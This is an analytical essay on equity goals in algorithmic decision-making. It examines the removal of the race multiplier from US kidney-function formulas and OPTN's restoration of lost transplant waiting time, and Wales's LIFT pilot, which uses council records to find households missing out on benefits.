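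European law gives governments more explicit permission to favor disadvantaged groups, which it calls positive action. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give specific advantages to the underrepresented sex at work. A 2000 directive on racial equality lets them take measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice set limits in Kalanke (1995), when it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar preference because an individual man's circumstances could still outweigh it. These permissions for governments don't authorize a chatbot company to decide by itself which groups deserve help.

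### Replies to the objections

Developers can't avoid these choices by treating every group identically, because identical treatment can still affect groups differently. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found that models choosing which posts people see favored certain kinds of expression, which gave some demographic groups more exposure than others. The study can't rule out that the models had partly inferred who wrote each post. But a model that chooses posts based only on writing style will still favor the groups that use the style it prefers, even if nobody intended this.

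"No effort is needed" is also a political answer to a question about affirmative action. When an ordinary user asks such a question, a chatbot could present the relevant employment figures and the main arguments and let the user decide, which would answer much of the objection about standing. The benchmark's three-choice format can't credit a model for this. A hiring tool doesn't have this option because it has to rank the applicants somehow.

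Developers can also pursue many equity goals by focusing on need, without using protected traits. Mota and colleagues' donation site directed money to poor schools by ranking them on economic need, not on their students' race. The feedback experiment offered the same service to authors of all backgrounds. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest as a guide the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should most benefit the least advantaged. The principle does not define the least advantaged by race or sex.

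Helping people based on need is easier to defend in court and may win broader support, but it can't replace every group-based measure. A company needs data on race to find out whether its hiring tool rejects qualified Black applicants. Some of those applicants may be well off, so a program based on income would not help them.

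## Removing race from a kidney formula and giving back waiting time

For more than two decades, American laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that gave Black patients a better result than other patients with the same blood test. The researchers who designed the formulas wanted accurate estimates, but a better result could put a patient later in line for a transplant. The national transplant network removed race from the calculation in 2022. In 2023 it began to use race again, to find Black patients who had lost waiting time and give it back.

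### How a multiplier delayed the start of the wait

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter waste from the blood. Measuring it directly is difficult, so doctors estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A lower estimated GFR (eGFR) means worse kidney function.

A US patient can start accruing waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney once her eGFR is 20 or less or she starts dialysis. Her place in line then depends largely on how long she has waited (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*). The wait averages three to five years and can be far longer in some parts of the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

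According to ConsultantLive, the first widely used equation, from 1999, multiplied a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.210, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. The justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception with no evidence behind it.

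For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Without the last factor, a 59-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 has an eGFR of 18.0, so he qualifies. If his doctor has recorded him as Black, his eGFR is 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9, and he does not qualify.

A Black patient's kidney function therefore had to fall to 20/1.159 = 17.3 on the scale used for everyone else before he qualified. If it fell by two points a year, that would take an extra 1.4 years. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold significantly sooner without the race factor. Obayemi and colleagues give 1.9 years as the median delay predicted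 by such modeling.

The equation that replaced it in 2021 is not the old one with the 1.159 deleted. Researchers refitted it, which means they estimated all its numbers again without using race. For the same man it reads:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

| Equation | If recorded as Black | If recorded as another race |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

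The refitted equation lowers the estimate for Black patients and raises it for everyone else. The man in the example now qualifies whatever his race. But a white man of the same age with a creatinine level of 3.35 has an eGFR of 19.0 under the 2009 equation and 20.3 under the new one, so he now has to wait a little longer to qualify.

### Correcting the formula

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing organs in the US, banned race-based estimates from July 27, 2022. Transplant centers could use any formula without a race variable. The rule's stated purpose was to increase equity in access to transplants for Black candidates. OPTN decided in advance to judge the rule by measures that included how many Black patients received transplants and how many died waiting.

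The number of Black candidates added to the kidney waiting list changed little at first. Centers added 6,629 in the six months after the rule took effect, compared with 6,605 before, according to OPTN.

One possible reason is that a patient has to go through several doctors before reaching a transplant center. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) examined an earlier stage, referral to a kidney specialist, using the records of 547,194 adults at Stanford Health Care, which adopted the 2021 equation in December 2021. The new equation lowered Black patients' estimates by 10% on average and moved 18% of their test results into a more severe stage of disease. The researchers projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the change.

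| Black patients, per 10,000 per quarter | With the new equation | Projected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to a kidney specialist | 34 | 38 |
| Visits to a kidney specialist | 188 | 189 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the reclassified results, for patients of all races, moved between the two mildest stages, where a doctor might not refer anyone. Appointments also became scarcer, as the median wait between referral and visit grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023. Only 5% of the patients were Black, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a 43% fall in referrals to a 23% rise.

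### Giving back lost time

The 2022 rule applied only to new calculations. Suppose the man in the example had his test in March 2020 and joined the list in September 2021, when his race-adjusted estimate fell to 20. The new formula would not have changed his start date, so he would have stayed 18 months behind a white man with the same test results.

OPTN's board voted unanimously in December 2022 to fix this, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the system under contract. From January 5, 2023, centers had a year to tell all their candidates about the policy, identify those eligible and apply on their behalf. Candidates qualify if they are registered as Black and have a record of an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race factor. OPTN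 then moves their start date back to the date of that test, so the man in the example would get his 18 months.

Changing the formula removes a bias from future decisions, and nobody has to know whom the old one harmed. Restoring waiting time repairs the effect of past decisions on particular people, so someone has to find those people and work out how much time each of them lost. Most of the bias mitigation described so far changes only future decisions. Reweighting Amsterdam's fraud model, for example, did nothing for applicants whom caseworkers had already investigated needlessly.

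According to *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024), 13,528 patients had received extra waiting time by early January 2024. The median award was 1.7 years, half were between 0.9 and 2.9 years, and the largest was 21 years. Of these patients, 2,709 had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living one. Some of them would have received a transplant anyway, so these numbers alone don't show the policy's effect.

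### Whether more Black patients received kidneys

Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compares the two years before the 2022 rule with the two years after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients' share of new registrations | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Black patients' share of all kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Transplants to Black patients that took place before dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
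| Deaths per 100 patient-years among Black candidates | 5.14 | 4.27 |

Li describes these as the intended outcomes, but the waiting-time policy was in force for about 18 of the 24 months after the rule, so the table can't show which policy caused which change. The death rate also fell for every other group. The chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points for both Black and Asian candidates, and by 1.2 points for white candidates.

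Better evidence comes from studies that compare Black candidates with others month by month. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, analyzed 166,099 adults who were on the waiting list at some point in the 14 months before or after January 2023. They adjusted for characteristics such as age, diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis. Black candidates received deceased donors' kidneys at a significantly higher rate after the policy began, while similar candidates of other races did not. Deaths fell in both groups, with no apparent difference between them.

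A larger study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 candidates between January 2022 and June 2025, of whom 21,119 received a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, ConsultantLive reports. That is an average of 2.4 years each, though the median was again 1.7. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy change, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly, according to HCPLive (2026).

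After the rise, the rate leveled off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, or slowly declined, according to HCPLive. This is roughly what one would expect from a one-time correction. Patients whose restored time moved them to the front of the line received kidneys soon afterwards, and those still waiting had gained less time or had further to go.

The policy applied to every center at once, so researchers could not compare Black candidates it covered with similar ones it did not. But the policy is the most likely cause of the rise, given its timing and its absence among other candidates. Among the cases examined so far, this is the strongest evidence that correcting an algorithm's effects improved the position of the people it had harmed.

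### Patients without the right records

Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has the largest transplant center in Illinois. Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 Black patients there whom UNOS had identified as candidates for extra time.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received time back | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
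| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 298.5 years of waiting time in total, with a median of 1.7 years, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Almost as many patients gained no time because staff could not find an old test that met the rules. Obayemi and colleagues cite similar studies at two other centers, where 26% and 54% of patients gained time. Schold's research, as described by Glasgow, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide gained time in the policy's first year.

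OPTN requires evidence because it can't otherwise know whether a patient lost two months or ten years. A center can submit a report that shows both estimates, or recalculate a race-based one. Either way, the patient must have been tested and the center must find the result, but results of blood tests done by emergency rooms, family doctors and commercial laboratories often don't reach the transplant center's records. Obayemi and colleagues also mention reports of clinics erasing their old race-based results.

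Some of the 104 may have lost no time to the formula. A person who first learns of his kidney disease when he needs emergency dialysis has no earlier test for the formula to distort. A lack of medical care may have harmed him more than the race factor did, but this policy doesn't remedy that. A patient who saw a doctor every three months probably has a test from just after his kidney function crossed the threshold. Among people the formula harmed equally, the policy is therefore likely to give back the most waiting time to those who had the best care.

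Schold suspects that such differences in access explain part of the variation between centers. The Northwestern data neither confirm nor rule this out. The patients who received waiting time were similar to the others in insurance, education and neighborhood deprivation, but the sample was small and everyone in it was already on a transplant list.

Whether patients regain waiting time also depends on how thoroughly their transplant center searches for records. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records a warning from one commenter during the public consultation that patients would lose out wherever a center "either cannot or will not" provide the staff. All 230 active kidney programs later declared that they had reviewed their lists and submitted every required application, but these declarations don't show whether staff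 checked only their own computer systems or also telephoned dialysis clinics. Delays mattered too, because some patients died or left the list before anyone had reviewed their cases. Howell's figures show 145 applications processed in the first two months, compared with 2,320 in June 2023 alone.

*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposes tightening the rules. Each center would need a written protocol listing the sources it searches. It would have to tell every candidate whether it had found a qualifying record, and tell those for whom it had requested waiting time whether they had received it. A patient who knows that her center found nothing can look for an old test herself, and OPTN says patients can sometimes supply the records. Obayemi and colleagues also want centers to provide staff who help patients request old results. OPTN could also award a standard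 amount of time to candidates whose records are missing, but this would give some people time they had never lost, putting others in line at a disadvantage.

A candidate's recorded race can be wrong. A candidate registered as white cannot receive waiting time, even if an earlier doctor recorded her as Black and her laboratory raised her estimated kidney function. The proposal would therefore require centers to confirm each candidate's race. OPTN's committee agreed with commenters that centers should take care not to exclude people of mixed background.

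### Accuracy for different groups

Some kidney specialists objected that removing race would make the estimates worse. Andrew Levey had led the work on the earlier equations, and in a 2020 commentary quoted by MDedge, he and his coauthors asked for a "more cautious approach" that would keep the estimates accurate without disadvantaging any racial group.

They had a point, since Cusick and colleagues report that the 2021 equation underestimated directly measured kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in others. The equation gives the same result for people with the same age, sex and creatinine level, but its errors differ by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel raised the same problem about risk scores that ignore sex.

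For access to transplants, these errors favor Black patients, who qualify slightly early, over other patients, who qualify slightly late. In other decisions, a low estimate can do harm. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (Shrestha, Haq and colleagues, 2024), doctors can start patients on SGLT2 inhibitors, which protect the kidneys, only at an eGFR of 20 or more. The man in the example could have started them with his old estimate of 20.9 but not with his new one of 19.3.

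Keeping the race factor would not have made the estimates accurate. Zelnick and colleagues found that commonly used estimates matched measured kidney function poorly in Black adults. A yes-or-no question about race is also a crude way to correct for muscle, since it gives a slight Black woman the same percentage increase as a Black weightlifter. A better option is to test for cystatin C, a substance in the blood that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Shrestha and colleagues recommend using both when an estimate could change a treatment decision. OPTN's rule allows this, and Levey and colleagues also suggested using cystatin C.

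### The cost to other candidates

There are far fewer donated kidneys than people who need them, and moving one candidate up the list moves others down. Defenders of the policy reply that it did not reduce transplants for anyone else, as ConsultantLive reports. This is true of the totals, since in Li's figures transplants rose between the two periods by 18% for Black patients and 8% for everyone else.

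But the totals rose because more kidneys became available. If Black patients' share had stayed at 28.4%, about 980 more of the transplants in the later period would have gone to other people. The waiting-time policy caused only part of this shift, but some candidates must have waited longer because of it. For the same reason, Obayemi and colleagues are too certain when they write that the restored time "undoubtedly" saved lives. It probably saved the lives of some Black patients, but other people who needed those kidneys had to wait for different ones. Lyden and colleagues also found no difference in deaths.

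The better defense is that candidates who moved down the list had been ahead of Black patients only because of the race factor. They did nothing wrong, but they had no strong claim to keep that advantage. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to levelling down doesn't apply, because each kidney one candidate loses goes to another.

This defense is weakest for the time before a candidate registered. A candidate who qualifies by eGFR normally earns no waiting time for that period, even if her estimate had been below 20 for years, but the policy backdates a Black candidate's time to her old test. About 31% of the registrations that received extra time dated from 2023, after the formula had changed, so all their restored time must come from before they joined the list. A white patient whose doctor referred her late gets nothing for the same period. In effect, OPTN assumes that every Black candidate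 would have registered as soon as her estimate allowed, which is too generous in some cases. Assuming that none would have registered earlier would be worse, though, because the inflated estimates were one reason that doctors referred Black patients late.

### Barriers before the waiting list

Restored waiting time helps only patients who join the transplant waiting list. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a meta-analysis, found that Black patients had 20% lower odds of joining the list than white patients, and 60% lower odds of receiving a kidney from a living donor. Living donors are usually relatives or friends, and no change to the waiting list would increase the number of living donors.

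Among people already on the list, Black candidates were more likely than white ones to receive a deceased donor's kidney within a year of registering, even before the 2022 rule (24% compared with 21%). This is probably partly because many Black candidates join the list only after long periods on dialysis, which count as waiting time. Black patients would therefore appear to be doing well on a bias metric that started at registration.

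Black Americans are also at least three times as likely as white Americans to progress to kidney failure, according to Cusick and colleagues. They attribute this partly to poverty, worse housing and lower rates of health insurance, and warn that work on equations should not divert effort from addressing these causes. Khazanchi, who calls the waiting-time policy "reparative", says in Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* that Black patients still do not receive transplants equitably.

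### Algorithmic reparation

Some scholars think repair should be the main aim of work on algorithms and inequality. Davis, Williams and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic reparation*, argue that mathematical fairness methods "invariably fall short" because they can't address inequalities built into society, particularly where several kinds of disadvantage overlap. According to an account of their work in Tech Policy Press, the methods are based on the assumption that society rewards merit and that unfairness comes from human bias, in which case removing the bias would be enough. Davis and colleagues think society is already unequal, so a system that treats everyone neutrally will reproduce the inequality. Davis and Williams (2026) build on this in *The Injustice of Fairness*, arguing that repair and redress should replace fairness as the basis of algorithmic ethics.

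Their diagnosis resembles Green's, but Green looks mainly at present conditions and future reforms, while reparation also addresses what people are owed for the past. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) mentions reparative proposals for housing, such as using algorithms to estimate the cost of reparations or to direct loans to redress discriminatory housing policies.

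The kidney policy supports part of this argument. Correcting the formula did not restore the waiting time that existing candidates had already lost under the old one. They got it back only because OPTN deliberately revisited past calculations and took race into account. A rule against ever using race would have protected the new calculations from bias, but it would also have prevented OPTN from restoring that time.

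However, the policy was workable for reasons that rarely hold elsewhere. The harm came from a known number, 1.159 or 1.210, so anyone with an old test result can calculate what a patient's estimate should have been. The loss was in waiting time, which OPTN could restore directly. Repairing the effects of housing discrimination would require estimating what a family's wealth would have been without decades of unfair refusals, and then deciding who should pay. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, points out that philosophers disagree even about what "reparations" means.

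The policy is also much narrower than what Davis and colleagues have in mind. It undoes the effect of one multiplier but doesn't address poverty or poor access to doctors. It offers nothing to people who died before 2023, or to those who had already received a transplant after an unnecessary delay. Some of those affected may sue. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to proceed with a discrimination suit alleging that UNOS delayed his transplant by inflating his kidney function scores (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*).

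## Wales: using council records to find unclaimed benefits

Councils in Wales have searched their own records for people who are missing out on benefits, much as American transplant centers searched old medical records for patients who were owed waiting time. From January 2025 to March 2026, the Welsh Government paid for 12 of the country's 22 councils to use the Low Income Family Tracker (LIFT), software that lists households that appear to qualify for a benefit but don't receive it. The company Policy in Practice developed LIFT and sells it to councils across Britain.

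From the start, the Welsh pilot aimed to raise the incomes of poor households rather than to repair a biased model, so it is a clear case of a proactive equity goal, with equity defined by need. Alma Economics' *Review of the Local Authority Data-Led Benefit Take-Up Pilot in Wales* (2026), which the Welsh Government commissioned, cites an estimate that only 62% of families entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, were claiming it. Some people don't know they qualify, others are put off by the forms, and some are ashamed to claim.

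Alma Economics describes the pilot's aim as exploring how well data analysis could raise take-up, and mentions no target for how much unclaimed money the councils should recover. The Welsh Government has estimated that £2 billion of benefits goes unclaimed in Wales, according to CDPS, a Welsh public body for digital services. But a government campaign in January 2026 put the figure at around £1 billion a year, as reported by Gregory (2026) in *Cost of living crisis leaves £1bn in support unclaimed across Wales*.

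### From a household record to a letter

A council already has details of every household that receives Housing Benefit or a reduction in council tax, and it can ask the UK government for permission to reuse Universal Credit data. LIFT applies the rules of other benefits to these records. Suppose Pension Credit raised a single pensioner's income to £230 a week, and Mrs. Evans's Housing Benefit claim said she lived alone on £200 a week. If her record showed no Pension Credit, she would appear to be missing £30 a week, or £1,560 a year. The real rules also depend on factors such as savings and disability, so LIFT has to make assumptions when a record lacks that information.

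Staff could do this by hand, but few had the time. Before the pilot, some councils wrote to far more people than necessary, and others only posted on social media.

Setting up the software took almost five months on average. Each council's lawyers and data protection officers had to approve sharing the data with the company, and the national benefits or tax department had to approve its reuse. The licenses began in January 2025, but the councils started using LIFT only between April and July.

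Once staff had a list, they usually sent a letter of no more than two pages, in Welsh and English, with a phone number. One council avoided brown envelopes because people associate them with debt. Many letters gave contact details for Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people complete their claims, which seemed to make the letters more credible. Some councils followed up with a text or phone call two or three weeks later, and a few visited people at home.

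### What the councils reported

Most councils began with Pension Credit. They then tried other benefits, such as Attendance Allowance, which is for pensioners who need care, and Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which is for people with disabilities or long-term illnesses.

| Benefit | Awards following a campaign | Average value of an award per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pension Credit | 5 to 30 | £3,800 |
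| Attendance Allowance | 5 to 40 | £4,500 |
| PIP | Up to 15 | £7,000 |

A typical campaign targeted 100 to 250 households, and about 15% of them later received the benefit. A council's campaigns together brought its residents about £200,000 a year on average. This average excludes councils that never ran a campaign or had no figures to report, so multiplying it by 12 would overstate the total.

The Welsh Government's *Benefit Take-up* (2025) lists the software contract at £416,600, or about £35,000 per council. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, gave the Welsh parliament's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2025) a figure of £550,000. Sales tax may explain part of the difference. Neither figure appears to include council staff time, and some councils had to create new posts. A council that won its residents £200,000 a year probably got good value from a £35,000 license, but Alma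 Economics did not do a cost-benefit analysis.

Of the nine councils that Alma Economics classified, four had made LIFT part of their routine work and wanted to keep it. Three found it useful but lacked the staff to follow up properly, and two struggled to use it for most of the pilot. One council had understood from the company's early figures that more than 2,000 local pensioners were missing out on Pension Credit, but then received a list of 150 to 180. A two-person team found that many people on its lists already received the benefit or didn't qualify, so checking the lists added to its workload.

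Residents' views are much less clear because Alma Economics struggled to recruit claimants and relied on council staff and advice organizations instead. These sources said some people suspected a scam, and others feared that the council would force them into work or take away their existing benefits. Alma Economics nevertheless concludes that the pilot reduced stress and anxiety and increased trust in government. This may well be true of a pensioner who gained £3,800 a year, but Alma Economics did not measure these effects, and the letters evidently made some people more anxious.

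### How many awards were due to the letters

The pilot had no control group. Councils generally counted an award as a success if it came at the right time after a letter, or if staff or Citizens Advice could trace it to the letter. Some of the people who received these awards would have claimed anyway.

An earlier trial by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions gives an idea of how many households would have claimed without a letter. The department used Housing Benefit records to find likely candidates for Pension Credit and wrote to them. Within four months, 27.5% had claimed, compared with 4.6% of a similar group that got no letter. If the Welsh baseline was also 4.6%, a council that wrote to 133 households and saw 20 awards would have seen about six of those awards anyway. The letters would have produced the other 14 or so, which is still a worthwhile result.

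Alma Economics also compared weekly Pension Credit figures for participating and non-participating councils up to mid-November 2025, and found similar trends. The comparison could have missed an effect of the letters. A typical council has about 400 new Pension Credit awards a year, so 20 more would be a rise of 5%, which is hard to detect in fluctuating weekly figures. Most campaigns began in the second half of the pilot and awards took three or four months to come through, so many would have come too late to be counted. The comparison was also imperfect because councils had volunteered for the pilot and two of the non-participating councils were using LIFT at their own expense.

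Policy in Practice reports much larger gains, but it has an interest in selling the software. Its *Denbighshire County Council unlocks over £2 million for residents in 8 months* (2026) describes one of the pilot councils. The £2 million is an estimate of what residents will receive over their lifetimes, and the yearly figure is £817,701. (The amounts listed for separate benefits add up to £828,157.) The 17 Pension Credit claims are in line with what other councils told Alma Economics. But more than two thirds of the money comes from 112 households that claimed PIP or an addition to Universal Credit for people too ill to work. No council in the review reported more than 15 PIP awards after a campaign. The two counts don't cover quite the same benefits, but the difference is large enough that someone independent should check it.

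According to Wales247, the company's founder had spoken of more than £42 million in unclaimed support in Denbighshire. Even the company's own figure for the result is about 2% of that. Policy in Practice's *Welsh government launches country wide benefit take up campaign* (2025) also says that take-up from the department's national campaigns is about half that from local ones. The department's trial doesn't fit this claim, since its 27.5% is well above the 15% that Welsh councils reported, but the comparison is rough because the first figure is for claims and the second is for awards.

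### Who enrolls because of a letter

Even a reliable count of extra awards would not show whether they went to the people who needed them most. Economists disagree about who will respond when claiming becomes easier. Some expect it to be the better-off among those entitled, because tedious forms mainly deter people who have little to gain. Others expect it to be the neediest, because the forms mainly deter people who are already struggling. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested this in *Take-Up and Targeting* with SNAP, the US program that helps poor people buy food.

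They worked with 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for SNAP but weren't enrolled, and randomly assigned them to three groups.

| What people received | Enrolled within nine months |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6% |
| Information that they probably qualified | 11% |
| The same information and an offer of help applying | 18% |

Information alone raised enrollment by 5 percentage points, and information plus phone help from an organization called Benefits Data Trust raised it by 12. The organization's *SNAP Take-up and Targeting* puts the average value of the assistance at $1,300 a year. Welsh councils also found that letters worked better when someone helped people to claim, and this trial is much firmer evidence for that.

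But the people who enrolled because of the outreach were less needy than the average enrollee in the control group. They received lower benefits and were less sick. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think needier people may face greater obstacles to making the choice that is best for them, in which case judging outreach by enrollment alone overstates how much good it does. The extra enrollees still qualified for food assistance, so the outreach did help poor people, though not the poorest.

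A Belgian trial seems to show the opposite. The country's largest health insurer had to write to members whose tax records suggested that they qualified for Increased Reimbursement, a program that lowers what poor households pay for health care. It spread the letters over 18 months to limit the work for its offices, and researchers randomly chose which of some 55,000 households would get theirs first. Households still waiting for a letter were the control group. The letters raised take-up by 10 to 15 percentage points, to three or four times the level in the control group. The researchers concluded that the mailing had reached those in greatest need, because the households that responded used more health care than those that didn't.

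To see whether the two trials really conflict, it helps to know how researchers identify the people who enroll because of a letter. They can't pick them out individually, but they can work out their average characteristics. Suppose four in every 100 control households enroll, and these spend €1,000 a year on health care on average. Among households that got a letter, 12 in every 100 enroll, with average spending of €800. About four of those 12 would have enrolled anyway, and should resemble the four in the control group. The average for the other eight must then be:

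(12 × €800 − 4 × €1,000) ÷ 8 = €700

In the Belgian trial, people who enrolled because of the letter had spent less on health care, and had fewer days of sickness and unemployment, than those who would have enrolled anyway. The American result was much the same. The Belgian group looked needy only when compared with people who got a letter and still didn't enroll, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's main result isn't based on that comparison. The two trials' results are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest. People in the greatest need often claim without prompting, and letters tend to bring in the next neediest group.

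The Belgian result is still encouraging, because a council that sends letters wants to know which non-claimants it fails to reach. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the households that never enrolled were entitled to the program. Low spending on health care is also ambiguous, since some people spend little because they are healthy and others because they can't afford a doctor.

### Higher take-up, with the smallest gains for the poorest

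Suppose a council writes to 200 pensioners who are entitled to a benefit but don't claim it. The poorest 100 each miss out on £4,000 a year, and the other 100 each miss out on £2,000. Many of the poorest are ill or distrust official letters, so few of them reply.

| | Poorest 100 | Other 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Awards without the letters | 5 | 5 |
| Awards with the letters | 10 | 35 |
| Extra awards | 5 | 30 |
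| Extra income for the group per year | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| Average gain per pensioner | £200 | £600 |

Take-up among the 200 rises from 5% to 22.5%, and they gain a total of £80,000 a year. Nobody is worse off, but the poorest were owed two thirds of the unclaimed money and received only a quarter of the gain, so the gap between their average income and that of the others has widened by £400. A council that counted only awards would not notice this, so a project with a proactive goal needs an equity evaluation as much as bias mitigation does.

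The council might do better by visiting the poorest pensioners at home. A full-time employee of one Welsh council visited 100 households, and 24 of them claimed new benefits. If visits worked as well here, the poorest group would have 19 extra awards, worth £76,000 a year, instead of five. Visits cost far more than letters, so the council would need to know who was ignoring the letters before deciding which households to visit.

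Alma Economics did not report whether poorer households responded more or less often than others. The councils had some of the information needed to find out, since LIFT uses data on household finances. Most councils wrote to people in small batches, so they could also have easily created a control group by choosing the order at random, as in Belgium, and comparing households contacted early with those contacted later.

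Such a trial would not have needed many households. By the formula used earlier for the trial of race-blind charging, about 280 would be enough to detect a rise in awards from 5% to 15%, and about 1,100 would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in that rise between poorer and less poor households. Twelve councils each writing to 100 to 250 households would have reached 1,200 to 3,000.

The Welsh Government signed the £50,000 contract for the review on October 23, 2025, according to its publication *A Review of the Local Authority Data Led Benefit Take-up pilot* (2025). This was more than nine months after it awarded the software contract, and too late for the reviewers to randomize the letters that councils had already sent in some campaigns.

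Some benefits can reach people even if they don't answer a letter. Policy in Practice says that Wrexham was the first Welsh council to match LIFT data with school records and enroll pupils for free school meals automatically. Families don't have to apply, so those who are good at filling in forms no longer have an advantage. Automatic enrollment would be harder for Attendance Allowance, because a council's financial records don't show how much care someone needs.

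### Missing people and mistaken letters

LIFT covers only people who already receive Housing Benefit, Universal Credit or a council tax reduction. A pensioner who has never claimed any of these is not in the data, however poor she is. Policy in Practice is working on a version that uses other data. Until then, councils will need other ways to find people who claim nothing, such as through doctors or community groups. An evaluation based only on LIFT's lists would overlook these people.

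The lists also include people who don't qualify. In an early round of the Department for Work and Pensions' trial, a large share of the letters went to people who were not entitled to Pension Credit. In Belgium, the insurer approved about 80% of applications from the control group but only 70% from households that had received a letter, partly because the income data were out of date. Someone who gets a letter by mistake can spend a day gathering documents for nothing, and may be less likely to trust the next one. Councils can reduce these errors by checking names against other records, but that takes staff time and delays help for people who do qualify.

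### Privacy and enforcement

To find people who are missing out on benefits, a council has to put together detailed information about poor households, most of which never asked it to. Powys County Council's *Low Income Family Tracker (LIFT)*, a notice to residents, says that the council combines benefit records with data on housing tenants. Privacy rules limit who can see such information, which sometimes makes it harder to help the people the rules protect. Citizens Advice often couldn't phone residents because councils weren't allowed to pass on their numbers, so it trained council staff to make the calls.

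A council could use the same data against the people it set out to help. A council that can calculate that Mrs. Evans receives £30 a week too little can also look for pensioners who receive too much. Amsterdam's Smart Check used information about people's assets and past benefits to decide whom to investigate. Alma Economics mentions no case of a Welsh council using LIFT to look for fraud, but help and enforcement are already hard to separate in places. Powys lists rent arrears among the subjects of its campaigns, although it offers tenants confidential advice on debt. On its website, Policy in Practice advertises an English council's progress from preventing homelessness to "arrears recovery using data".

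Helping a tenant claim a benefit so that she can pay her rent is good for her and for the council. But the council could also use the list to decide whom to pursue for debts, and residents can't know which it intends. Denbighshire used LIFT to offer support with finding work to people with complex needs, and only a handful signed up, which Policy in Practice attributes partly to anxiety among residents. Councils could promise in their letters, and in the agreements under which they obtain the data, not to use the lists for debt collection or fraud investigations. They would give up some money they are owed, but people, especially the poorest, may have reason to fear these uses, and those who do won't claim.
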